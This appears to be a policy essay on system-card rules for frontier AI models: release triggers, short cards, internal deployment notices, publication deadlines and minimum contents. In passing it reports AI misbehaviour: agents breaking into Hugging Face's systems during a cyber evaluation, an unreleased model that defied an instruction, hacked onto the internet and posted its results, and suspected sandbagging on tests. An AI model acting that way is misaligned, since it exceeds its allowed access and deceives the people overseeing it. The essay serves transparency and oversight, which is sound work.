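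OpenAI's argument for its position is sensible. A developer should release a model only if it is safe even when customers build their own scaffolding around it. Customers can already come close to Pro by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. Extra tests of Pro would therefore add little, but only if the developer tested the standard model with scaffolding of similar strength. Otherwise, both the standard model and Pro may be more capable than the card suggests. OpenAI's own governance framework treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, partly because scaffolding keeps improving.

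The proxy is therefore good enough when a model is far below a threshold but poor when it is close to one. If the threshold on a test is 80, a model that scores 40 is unlikely to cross it by making several attempts at each question, but a model that scores 76 might. The GPT-5 card used this reasoning for biology. A general rule should require the same approach for every category where the standard model is near a threshold, and the card should state the result.

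More recently, OpenAI has given separate results for products that share a version number, in its card for two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol. According to the commentator Zvi, OpenAI reports in the card that Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, and that Sol did not. OpenAI treats these as two models, so they differ slightly from the Pro case, but the same format would work for a Pro version.

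### Four releases and four triggers

Two real releases and two made-up ones show how the triggers differ. The real ones are GPT-4.1, treated as if SB 53 had already been in force, and GPT-5.4 Pro, assumed to use the same trained model as GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the first made-up case, a company opens an "experimental" preview of a new model to anyone with an account. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train and is the company's best so far, though a rival has a better one. In the second, a company gives an existing frontier model a small amount of extra training on programming, which leaves it about as capable overall but much better at breaking into computer systems.

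The four wordings are:

- SB 53: the release is a new frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a substantially modified version of one.
- Frontier: the model is more powerful overall than any model already on the market.
- Label: the developer describes the release as a frontier model.
- Gain: the release scores higher on tests of dangerous skills than the developer's last model with a card.

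| Release | SB 53 | Frontier | Label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Unclear without the training figure | Probably not | No | Depends on which earlier model is the baseline |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Probably not | Arguable | No | Probably |
| "Experimental" preview | Yes, unless the company claims the preview is mainly for evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned coding variant | Only if the company considers it substantially modified | No | No | Yes, if the tests include cyberattacks |

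A rule based on the label misses all four releases, while one based on the frontier might cover GPT-5.4 Pro. To apply the frontier rule, the company and its critics would have to agree on how to compare models "overall", and the case for Pro was weakest on autonomous programming tasks.

SB 53 handles the preview better but leaves a gap. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This usefully lets a company send a model to outside testers before release, but the company could also argue that thousands of people trying a free preview are helping to evaluate it. Google's framework has a narrower exception for low-risk releases, such as access for a small number of trusted testers. A rule should go a little further and limit the exception to testers the company has chosen by name, so that it doesn't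 cover anything members of the public can sign up for. The best-known reason to close this gap is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in 2025 before publishing its card.

SB 53 probably doesn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro either. Its threshold counts training compute, and on the assumption above, Pro had no extra training. A lawyer could argue that new scaffolding substantially modifies a model, but the law defines a model by its training and gives little support for that reading.

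The coding variant matters because programming skill and hacking skill are closely related. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the company's first to reach its "High" risk category for cybersecurity. A rule that covers only flagship models could miss a specialised model that crosses a threshold first.

The gain wording gives the best results, although two of its entries need explaining. GPT-4.1 would probably show a gain over GPT-4o, the model it improved on, but perhaps none over OpenAI's strongest model with a card. A company would prefer to compare against the stronger model, because that makes a gain less likely. That comparison is fair for dangerous skills, since the public already has access to the stronger model, but safeguards should be compared with those of the model customers are switching from,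 because customers need to know whether the new one is easier to misuse.

Testers can also disagree about whether there has been a gain. According to Zvi's account of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another evaluator, found both improvements and declines. Zvi suspects that the model recognized the tests and held back, but the evidence does not prove this. A company relying only on its own results could have concluded that it had no gain to report.

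Each trigger misses some releases, so the better approach is to require a card by default. A rule could require any developer that has trained a frontier model to publish a card for every general-purpose model, version or setting it offers to the public. If the developer published a short card, it would have to show that this was enough. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 would need a card whatever its training figure was, and so would Pro, whether or not it is a separate model.

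### A short card for small changes

Such a rule would be impractical if every card had to be as long as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which is more than 200 pages. Developers update their models often, and some updates fix safety problems. Requiring months of testing for each update would delay those fixes, and companies would probably copy old text into new cards.

Short cards already exist, and they can still include something new. OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 card for GPT-5.1 with updated results from its basic safety tests. The addendum included tests that OpenAI had recently added to its pre-release review, which cover how models respond to people showing signs of psychosis or mania and whether users become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

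The EU code has a similar idea, which lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed and accepted. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks relevant to the risks, bring no materially different kinds of risk, and have no other known feature likely to increase risk. The company can then do less for that model. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company reconsiders the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, but it doesn't have to update the report if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

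The last exception is risky because it depends on a planned release. If the newer model is delayed by three months, the older one stays in use with an outdated report. The exception should lapse if the new model does not appear within the month.

A public rule could borrow the comparison with a reference model and require the developer to publish it. A developer could use a short card if a release met five conditions:

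1. On every test of dangerous skills in its last full card, the release scores no more than a set margin higher.
2. On tests of safeguards, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, it does no more than a set margin worse than the model it replaces.
3. The developer ran these tests on the strongest setting that customers can buy.
4. The release gives the model no important new way to act, such as control of a user's computer.
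5. The developer does not advertise an improvement in an area where its safety framework tracks dangerous skills.

The short-form card would name the full card it relies on, describe what changed, list the old and new scores side by side, and name the person who approved the short form. Most of this would fit on two pages.

Companies could use the short card to avoid a full assessment, much as they could by calling a release "not a frontier model", and they could do it through a series of small updates. For example, if the margin is 3 points, a company could release five updates that each score 2 points higher than the one before. If the rule compares each update with its predecessor, all five qualify for a short card, and the final model scores 10 points higher with no full assessment. Comparing each update with the last full card would require a new full card at the second update, which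 is already 4 points higher. The rule must therefore always use a full card as the reference, never a short one.

A company could also choose tests on which nothing is likely to change. Requiring it to reuse the tests from the last full card prevents this, but only until a model gets nearly everything right on them, because later models then can't show much of a gain. A full card should state which tests still have room for improvement, and if a category has no such tests left, the next release needs a full assessment in that category.

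Pro versions are slow and expensive to run, so cost is a fair objection to testing them. But the two researchers ran their biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro for about $6,000, a small sum for a company launching a product. Condition 3 would have required OpenAI to run its tests on o3-pro, not just add a note referring readers to the o3 card. For GPT-5, OpenAI would have had to repeat the cyber and self-improvement tests on the Pro version as well as the biological ones.

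The short card is weakest in cases like GPT-4.1. The model's scores on dangerous skills were probably no higher than those of OpenAI's strongest model with a card, so it could have passed condition 1. If SplxAI's result was right, the model would have failed condition 2 and needed a full card. But OpenAI would have run the safeguard tests itself, and an easier set of questions might have shown no decline. Readers would at least have had OpenAI's figures to compare with SplxAI's, and SB 53 would forbid OpenAI from misleading them about catastrophic risk. Condition 5 also helps, since OpenAI had promised improvements in programming. It is debatable whether the framework tracks that area, so the rule should state that programming counts as part of cyber risk.

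The short card keeps an honest company from skipping tests whose results it expects to be unremarkable, though a dishonest company could still report false scores.

### Models in use inside the company

A card published on release day comes too late to warn of harm before release. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party has access to it, so a company can use a new model throughout its business without publishing a transparency report. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries on internal use, but the public cannot read them. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public records law and told the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office's yearly public report will cover critical safety incidents but need not cover the summaries.

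Before releasing Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that a model with advanced cyber skills could cause harm by itself, even if nobody intended to misuse it, during internal development as well as external deployment. In July 2026, its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. The break-in did not depend on customers having access, so a trigger based on external deployment would not have required a card beforehand.

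The duty to report incidents might not have covered it either. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Companies have started to include more about internal use in their cards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's card for Astra lists model isolation, checkpoint encryption, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The GPT-6.2 card also has a section on internal deployment, and Zvi describes the controls in it as similar to those on external use. These accounts are useful, but readers get them only when the company releases the model, and staff may have been using it for weeks or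 months by then.

The delay matters most for AI self-improvement, because a developer's own researchers are among the people most likely to use a model to build the next one. The GPT-6.2 card warns that a model could alter test code, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, and that the damage could carry over into later models. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally* released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

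The companies' own frameworks only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Google commits to fully assessing a model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. It also requires safeguards before high-risk internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research. For models that could help attackers, it requires deployment safeguards only for external release, since it does not expect its own staff to be the attackers.

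A public card for every internal model would be excessive. A company may save hundreds of checkpoints while training one model, and publishing details of each would help competitors and thieves more than the public. A short confidential notice would be more practical. A developer would file one with the Office of Emergency Services before putting a model into extensive internal use, if the model had reached a capability threshold or the developer could not rule this out. The notice would identify the checkpoint, the threshold, the completed tests and the safeguards in place. The office already has a confidential channel for the summaries, so the state would not need to build another.

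The rule would have to define extensive use, which SB 53 mentions but does not define. One workable definition is use by staff outside the team that trained the model, or use in which the model acts without a person approving each step. Developers will object that this covers a lot of ordinary work, and it does, but the notice applies only to models at or near a threshold, and the company should already have the required information before it gives such a model access to its own systems.

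When a company releases a model, the public card should give the date extensive internal use began and list the tests the company completed before then. Readers could then see whether the company had tested the model before relying on it. A model that is never released would still have no public card. A rule could require one, with sensitive details removed, for any model that stays in extensive internal use for a long time, following the precedent of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview.

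## Setting the publication date

A deadline for a system card needs a starting event and a length of time, and the choice of event can matter more than the length. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the public could use the model and 62 days before it released the finished version. It would therefore have missed a deadline set at first public access but met one set at the release of the finished version.

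### When the clock starts

A rule could start the clock at any of four points:

- when the company first uses the model internally
- when it gives a few chosen customers a preview
- when it opens the model to the public under a label such as "experimental"
- when the model reaches general availability, meaning that the company sells it as a finished product

If the deadline ran from first internal use, nearly every card would be late, because companies use their models before they sell them. Outsiders could not work out how late, since companies rarely publish the date of first internal use. But only a deadline that runs from first internal use covers harm from models that are never released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases at OpenAI, one of them the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model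 ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The confidential notice already proposed for internal use covers such cases, so only the deadline for that notice should run from first internal use.

Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave partners limited access to the model for defensive security work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* counts eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos*, the aim was to let them repair important software before anyone considered wider access. Outsiders had about two months to read the card before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June.

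Public access can come in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the launch, on February 2, 2025, of a tool that carries out long research tasks on the internet. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out on February 25. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that day that OpenAI was also opening the tool to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. The card was 23 days late if it was due at the Pro launch and on time if it was due at the Plus launch. The Pro launch is the fairer choice, since anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool from that day.

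General availability is the weakest of the four events because the company decides when it happens, and it may never happen. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro. The company notes under the list that it released the model only as an experimental one, so a deadline tied to general availability would never have applied.

The deadline for a public card should be counted from the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model for their own purposes. This includes preview partners and paying subscribers but not testers whom the company has chosen by name. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 lawmakers had asked Google to define deployment similarly, as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.

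If the rule also includes a waiting period, the wait should apply to public access but not to a limited preview. Otherwise, preview partners like Anthropic's would have to wait two weeks before they could start repairing their software. Partners should still get the card on their first day of access.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on March 25, 2025, as Google's "most intelligent AI model". Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that it led LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, by a significant margin. Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Google also promised prices within weeks for customers who wanted to use the model in production at scale. It opened the model to all Gemini users a few days later, according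 to its post *The latest AI news we announced in March*.

Google published nothing about safety testing at launch, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the company's practices. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that on April 2 a Google spokesperson told reporters the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025).

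This explanation is hard to accept. Google used the label to tell users that it might still change the model, but a card protects people from the model as it is now, and anyone with a Gemini account could already use it. Google had also advertised its lead over competitors, which is a good reason to expect a card.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16, 22 days after the model's March 25 release. By then Google was calling the model "Preview" instead of "Experimental", but the card's benchmark scores came from the March 25 version. Google confirmed in a later edition of the card that both names had referred to that version, so a change to the model cannot explain the delay. The April 16 card mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

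On April 28, according to PauseAI, Google updated the card to mention outside testers without naming them. On May 6 it released a new version of the model. By May 9, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covered both versions and included the missing results. Neither version had reached any of Google's critical capability levels, but the March version had reached an "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. This was probably the most important safety finding about the model, and readers may have waited up to 45 days for it.

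Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17, the same day a directory entry, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, lists for the release of the finished version. Google had announced in April that it would publish one detailed report per model family, after general availability. The report was on time by that rule, but it came 84 days after the first public access.

### Other cards, late and on time

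The table counts from the first day that the public, or anyone willing to pay, could use the product. The first five releases had late or disputed cards, and the other five had cards on the day of release.

| Release | First public access | Date of card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
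| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 ("last updated") | More than 8, at most 42 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | February 12, 2026 | February 19, 2026 (card for Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7, if both ran on the same model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 0 |
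| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 0 |

The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is a range because the date of the first card is uncertain. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) covered the July 9 launch event. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) reported that there was still no card eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives August 20 only as the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have appeared between July 17 and August 20.

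xAI's later cards are hard to place too. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, the company describes the model as already publicly available without giving the date when access began. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the date April 7, a week before Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page lists the model as generally available there. But a cloud company's date does not settle when xAI's own users first had the model. A rule should therefore require every card to give the date on which each group outside the company first got access.

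The Deep Think case is a dispute about which model Google had released. Gallagher describes it for The Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model. This would explain the large jump in the score, but better scaffolding on the old model might also explain it, and Google has not published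 enough to settle the question.

OpenAI has shown that a company can publish a system card on time when it decides to. It published a card for GPT-4.5 on the day of release, even though it called the model a "research preview" (OpenAI, 2025). The overdue card for deep research had come out two days earlier. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report on the day that Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card appeared. OpenAI also published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) when it released the product, and *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that the GPT-5.4 Thinking card came out with the model.

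### Less time for testing

When a card is late, outsiders cannot tell whether the company finished its tests before the launch. Kahn and Nolan quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who said Google's card might be late because the company had not finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, or because it was holding back finished results until the model reached all users.

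Google said it had tested the model before release, and OpenAI said the same in its card for deep research. If so, a launch-day deadline would have been reasonable, because both companies already had their results and only needed to write them up. The deadline would have been badly needed if they had in fact released their products without knowing the results.

Some reports suggest that companies have rushed their tests. In an article on the missing Gemini card, Transformer cited a Wired investigation that found a record of rushed testing in Google's product reviews. Wired reported that several reviewers had quit because they felt Google had not fully addressed their concerns, and that Google had later added new roles to its trust and safety teams. The investigation covered a range of products, so it does not show that Google skipped any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

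Developers' own dates also suggest that they now have less time to test models before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training, while Anthropic had at most three months to test the final version of Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough, because developers have automated many tests since 2023 and can reuse those they built for earlier models.

A publication deadline does not protect testing time, and a deadline on launch day may shorten it. A team that has to finish the card by then can drop a test or give outside testers fewer days. The card should therefore give the date the developer fixed the final checkpoint, the dates testing began and ended, and the number of days each outside tester had access, so that readers can see whether the testing period shrinks from one model to the next.

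### Four possible deadlines

A rule could allow a set time after release, such as 30 days, so that developers could write carefully and include what they learned from the first weeks of real use. But the card could not then influence the release, and it would be missing for much of the period when the model mattered most. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has put the median stay at the top of its capabilities index at about seven weeks, and 30 days is about 61% of that time. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card and the one for deep research would both have met this deadline. A company could also avoid the rule by replacing the model before the card was due. Google released its second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 days after the first, so with an allowance longer than that, the first version would have been replaced before its card was due. The rule would have to require the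 card even after the company withdrew the model.

With a same-day deadline, as in California's SB 53, customers have the card when they decide whether to use the model, and anyone can check compliance by comparing two dates. Meeting the deadline takes a developer little extra work if the tests are complete. But the card still comes after the decision to release, and a company under time pressure may publish a card with little detail at launch and add to it later, as Google did in April and May 2025 (although its first card was also late). A rule can limit this by judging compliance on the version public on release day.

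A public card with a waiting period is the only one of the four that lets customers, researchers and journalists respond before launch. Its main drawback is delay. It also tells competitors about the model before anyone can buy it, and a competitor with a model almost ready could hurry to launch first. The developer could evade the wait by publishing an incomplete card to start the period early, or by describing one checkpoint and releasing another. To prevent this, the waiting period should start only when every required item is public, and the card should include a digital fingerprint that the developer computes from the checkpoint's file. Almost any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so an auditor with access to the released model could compute its fingerprint and check whether it matches the one on the card.

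Finally, a developer could file the card confidentially before release and publish it on release day. Officials could see dangerous details that the company would remove from a public version, and competitors would learn nothing early. This approach depends on an agency with enough staff to read the filing and some power to respond. Customers and independent researchers would see the card too late to object. A company could weaken the rule by filing an early draft or by sending hundreds of pages the night before launch, so the rule needs to require a complete filing and a minimum number of days between filing and release. The EU code does neither, since it lets a signatory file on release day and send the supporting evidence later.

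Requiring a waiting period only for models that reach a capability threshold would exempt most releases, which are less dangerous. But companies decide for themselves whether their models reach a threshold, and a wait would give them a reason to decide that they do not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, described a similar effect in Gallagher's account, writing that the old version of the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Requiring the same wait for every full card avoids this problem. A release that qualifies for a short card, such as a small update, could go out the same day, which would also let a developer fix a safety problem quickly.

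### A release calendar

Suppose that a developer finishes training a new model on Monday, March 1, 2027, and has to publish a full card 14 days before public access. Its calendar might look like this:

1. March 1: the developer fixes the final checkpoint and records its fingerprint.
2. March 2 to 22: staff and outside evaluators run the tests while others draft the card.
3. March 23 to 26: the internal safety committee reviews the results and approves the release, subject to anything that comes up during the wait.
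4. March 29: the developer publishes the card with the fingerprint and the planned launch date.
5. March 30 to April 11: outsiders read the card and send questions, and the developer answers them and prepares its servers and customer support.
6. April 12: the developer releases the checkpoint described in the card.

Without the waiting period, the developer could have launched on March 29. If the model had then led Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, the median, its lead would have lasted until May 17. Launching on April 12 instead shortens that lead from 49 days to 35, or by about 29%. The same two-week wait would take up two-thirds of a three-week lead and about an eighth of a four-month lead.

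This calculation assumes that only one developer has to wait. If the rival that overtakes it on May 17 is under the same rule, the rival's launch also moves back by 14 days, and the lead is still 49 days long. Customers get each model two weeks later and each company's first revenue is delayed by the same amount, but neither company gains on the other. A developer loses the full 29% of its lead only if it waits alone, for example when a competitor is based in a country without the rule. This is a strong reason to set the wait in law or by agreement among the leading companies, but only a weak reason to drop it.

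Companies also already move their launches by about two weeks. Kilpatrick (2025) explained in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google had released the May version "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could use it before the company's annual conference. During some of the 14 days, the developer can do work it has to do anyway, such as strengthening safeguards, as long as that work does not change the checkpoint.

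### Testing an earlier checkpoint

Developers may reply that they can avoid most of the delay by testing an earlier checkpoint while training continues, then adding a short update on the final one. To check this, suppose the update takes ten days, with a week for repeating tests and three days for review. Times in the table are in days from the final checkpoint.

| Schedule | Card published | Launch | Days added by the wait |
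|---|---|---|---|
| All tests on the final checkpoint, no wait | 28 | 28 | None |
| All tests on the final checkpoint, 14-day wait | 28 | 42 | 14 |
| Early tests and update, no wait | 10 | 10 | None |
| Early tests, clock starts with the update | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Early tests, clock starts with the first card | 0, with the update on day 10 | 14 | 4 |

The reply is partly right. A developer that switches to early testing can wait the full 14 days and launch on day 24, sooner than one that tests late and does not wait. But competitors can also test early, and one that does so without waiting launches on day 10. The wait adds less than 14 days only if the clock starts with the first card, in which case it adds 4 days, or about 8% of a seven-week lead.

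Starting the clock with the first card is risky because the last stage of training can change a model. According to Google's May 2025 card, tests of Gemini 2.0 had made the company confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical capability level. That was correct, but when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google repeated only some of the cyber tests for the May 6 version, which solved 22 of the 48 challenges in one set, compared with 21 for the March version. A short update can therefore be enough when little has changed, but Google published this one three days after releasing the model, too late to affect the launch.

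A rule could let the clock start with a card on an earlier checkpoint on four conditions:

1. The first card contains every required item and gives the fingerprint of the checkpoint that the developer tested.
2. The developer names in that card the tests it will repeat on the final checkpoint, including all tests in any category where the model is close to a threshold.
3. The developer publishes the update, with the final checkpoint's fingerprint, at least three days before launch.
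4. The clock restarts if the final checkpoint reaches a threshold or alert threshold that the earlier one did not, or if a score moves by more than a set margin.

In the example, a restart on day 10 would move the launch from day 14 to day 24. A developer that expects large changes late in training would do better to test the final checkpoint from the start. The second condition matters because a developer that could choose afterwards which tests to repeat might leave out those most likely to cause a restart.

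### Corrections and old versions

Developers should correct mistakes in their cards, and a rule that punished every correction would encourage them to leave errors in place. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is in some ways a useful example to follow. The company dated the card August 12, 2026, revised it five days later, and listed the changes at the front, including corrected results on four tests. One was MASK, which measures how often a model lies. xAI's August 2025 safety framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, so a correction to that score could change whether a model meets a release rule. The list names the corrected tests but does not give the old and new scores or the reason for the changes.

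Google's handling of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card was worse, because each new version replaced the last at the same web address. In the April version, Google reported that the model broke safety rules on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the May version, that improvement was 0.8 points, while the improvement on text prompts had risen from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google reasonably explained in May that it had improved its tests and that the results were not comparable with those in earlier cards. But someone with only the May card could not see how much the estimates had changed. Other people saved copies of the April version, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* links to some of them.

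Google DeepMind's list of cards also loses information, since it dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card June 27, 2025 and omits the April date. A checker who relied on the list would conclude that the card was 94 days late instead of 22, so overwriting the earlier date can hurt the company as well as its critics.

Five rules would cover most of these problems:

1. The developer keeps every published version of a card at its own permanent address, and the newest version links to all the others.
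2. Each version shows the date of first publication as well as its own date.
3. For every changed result, the changelog gives the old figure, the new figure, the reason, and whether the change affects the decision statement.
4. The developer publishes a correction within five business days of confirming an error that affects a threshold, a safeguard or the decision to release. If this happens during the waiting period, the 14 days start again.
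5. All versions stay public for at least five years after the developer withdraws the model.

The last rule matters because companies retire models quickly. The same directory entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists December 1, 2026 as Google's shutdown date for the model, less than 18 months after the finished version came out. Researchers comparing safety results across several generations of models, or a court asking what a company knew when it released one, will need the cards long after the models are shut down.

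## Setting the minimum contents

The waiting period proposed above starts only when every required item is public, so a rule must list those items. The lists in the state laws are too loose for this purpose, since a large developer can satisfy them in fewer than 100 words. The table sets out nine items for a full card.

| Item | What the developer must state | What a reader cannot tell without it |
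|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The checkpoint behind each result, and how it differs from the released one | Whether the results apply to the product on sale |
| Thresholds | Each capability threshold, and whether the model reached it | How close the model came |
| Test design | Tasks, attempts, tools, effort to draw out the ability, human comparison | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test |
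| Results | Successes out of attempts, the range of uncertainty, discarded runs | Whether luck or selection explains the figure |
| Evaluation awareness | How often the model showed signs of knowing it was in a test, and the effect on results | Whether the model will behave the same way with customers |
| Safeguards | Results with and without them | What happens if a safeguard fails |
| Outside testers | Who they were, what they could use and for how long | Whether they had a fair chance of finding a problem |
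| Known failures | Harmful behaviour that remains, and anything worse than in the previous model | What customers should prepare for |
| Decision statement | The release rule, the evidence, who decided and why | Why the developer thought the model fit to release |

### The version tested

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran every test on a "near-final release checkpoint". That could mean the released model had a few more hours of training on refusals, or another week on programming. A reader who knew which could judge whether the cyber results still applied to the released model. The developer should give the fingerprint of each checkpoint it tested, describe any later training, and name the tests it repeated afterwards.

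The product also includes software around the model. xAI adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters when it offers Grok 4 Fast through its API, so the model may respond differently there than on its own. For every result, the card should show which of these additions were on.

Comparison models need the same treatment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may not match the figures OpenAI published at their launch. A reader comparing the Astra card with an older card could mistake a change in the older model or the test for progress by Astra.

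### Thresholds

Readers can check a finding about a threshold only if the developer has defined the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Readers can then ask whether Astra met one condition or both. But they could still disagree about how many systems count as "many," so the card should also name the test score or other evidence that the developer would accept as proof.

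Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon, announced on September 30, 2026, is harder to interpret. In a passage quoted in Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is "approaching" three thresholds, which concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. This could mean that Argon is near the thresholds or that it may already have passed them, and the two call for different safeguards. Zvi also found Google's table of thresholds confusing.

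A rule should require the developer to choose one of three findings for each threshold: reached, not reached, or cannot rule out. "Cannot rule out" should mean that the evidence is compatible with the model having reached the threshold. A single sentence covering all thresholds, such as item 9 in the minimal SB 53 report, can hide that a model came close to the threshold in one category but stayed well below it in the others.

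### Test design

*Tasks.* Readers need a description of each task to see whether it resembles the danger being tested for. According to Zvi, the GPT-6.2 card describes each of OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement in about a sentence. In one, the model gets code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and has to find the cause of the failure. In another, it has to speed up the training of a small language model. These descriptions show that the tests cover pieces of research work but not the choice of what to research.

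*Attempts.* The number of attempts can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page) in an automated test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack were independent, someone who tried 500 times against a model with a score of 99.79% would get through at least once about 65% of the time, since 0.9979 to the power of 500 is about 0.35. Real attacks are not independent, but a single percentage still gives little information about the risk from a persistent attacker. For another test, OpenAI used a better format, reporting how often the model got through a whole series of attacks without giving an unsafe answer, for series of different lengths.

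*Tools and effort.* Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, which includes writing better prompts, giving the model suitable software and removing its tendency to refuse. A low score may only mean that the testers gave up early, so the card should state how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, and which tools and time limits the model had.

A developer that adjusts a score for refusals should publish the raw counts next to it. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals as successes in its biological tests, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15 scores 60% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the tester leaves them out, and 75% if they count as successes. All three methods are defensible, but a company that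 switched methods between models could create or hide a gain. *GPT-6 Astra* suggests that OpenAI's adjustment for refusals may explain the few large increases in Astra's scores.

*Human comparison.* A model's 40% score is alarming if experts score 35% but reassuring if students score 90%. Zvi complained that he often could not tell what the scores in Google's Argon report meant. The card should report who the human testers were, how many took part, and whether they had the same time and tools as the model.

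### Results

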